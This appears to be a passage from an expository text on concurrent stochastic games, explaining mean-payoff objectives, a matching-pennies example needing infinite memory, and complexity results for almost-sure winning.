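The sender's problem combines a sure Büchi condition with an almost-sure co-Büchi condition, so it belongs in the last row, even though the strategy needs infinite memory. Player 1 needs no memory if the sure condition is co-Büchi, and finite memory is enough if the almost-sure condition is Büchi.

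### Average reward

Collecting a reward infinitely often does not guarantee a positive long-run average. If player 1 receives a reward of 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the average after 1,024 rounds is 11/1,024, or about 0.011, and it tends to zero. The long-run average therefore requires a different check from the one for Büchi conditions.

Suppose the largest reward is 1 and the smallest is 0, and player 1 wants a long-run average of exactly 1. In a turn-based game, player 1 can almost surely achieve this from exactly those states where it can almost surely satisfy a co-Büchi condition, namely that it receives a reward below 1 only finitely often. With memoryless strategies, the play ends up in a group of states that it keeps revisiting, and any reward below 1 in this group would recur often enough to lower the average.

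With simultaneous moves, the two conditions differ. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2014), in *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games*, show how much memory an average of 1 can require, using a variant of matching pennies. Both players show heads or tails:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | reward 1, play again | reward 0, play again |
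| Player 1 shows tails | reward 0, play again | reward 1 in every round from now on |

If player 1 shows tails with a fixed probability ε > 0, its average is almost surely at least 1 − ε. Either player 2 shows tails infinitely often, and the coins almost surely match on tails eventually, or player 2 eventually shows only heads, and player 1 misses a fraction ε of the rewards. No fixed ε guarantees an average of 1. With ε = 0, player 2 could show tails forever, and player 1 would get nothing.

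Player 1 can instead play in phases. In phase j, which lasts 2^(j²) rounds, it shows tails with probability 1/2ʲ. Phase 5 has about 34 million rounds, far more than all earlier phases together, and player 1 shows tails in about one round in 32. If player 2 shows only heads, the fraction of rounds without a match shrinks from phase to phase and the average tends to 1. If player 2 shows tails in even one per cent of the rounds of phase 5, player 1 can expect about 10,000 matches on tails, and a single one ends the contest. Player 1 therefore almost surely gets an average of 1.

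However, player 1 cannot ensure with probability one that it misses only finitely many rewards. Player 2 can show tails whenever player 1's probability of showing tails is below a small threshold, and heads otherwise. If player 2 lowers this threshold after every missed reward, then with positive probability player 1 misses infinitely many rewards and the two players never both show tails.

Although winning can require infinite memory, Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen's algorithm finds the states from which player 1 can almost surely get the maximal average in quadratic time, the same bound as for almost-sure reachability in concurrent games. The result depends only on which transitions have positive probability. If player 1 only needs an average arbitrarily close to the maximum, the winning set is the same, and a memoryless strategy is enough for each permitted shortfall. From every other state,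 player 2 has a single strategy that prevents player 1 from winning almost surely, but it may have to count rounds.

For targets below 1, the transition probabilities matter again. If a state always returns to itself and gives a reward of 1 with probability q in each round, and 0 otherwise, the average is almost surely q. We therefore need to know q to decide whether the average is at least 1/2, but to decide whether it equals 1 we only need to know whether a round without reward is possible.

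Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen proved that a polynomial algorithm for such thresholds, even one that works only for turn-based games with rewards of 0 and 1, would also give a polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games without chance and with arbitrary whole-number rewards. No polynomial algorithm for those games was known at the time, and the bound in the October 2026 manuscripts is quasi-polynomial.
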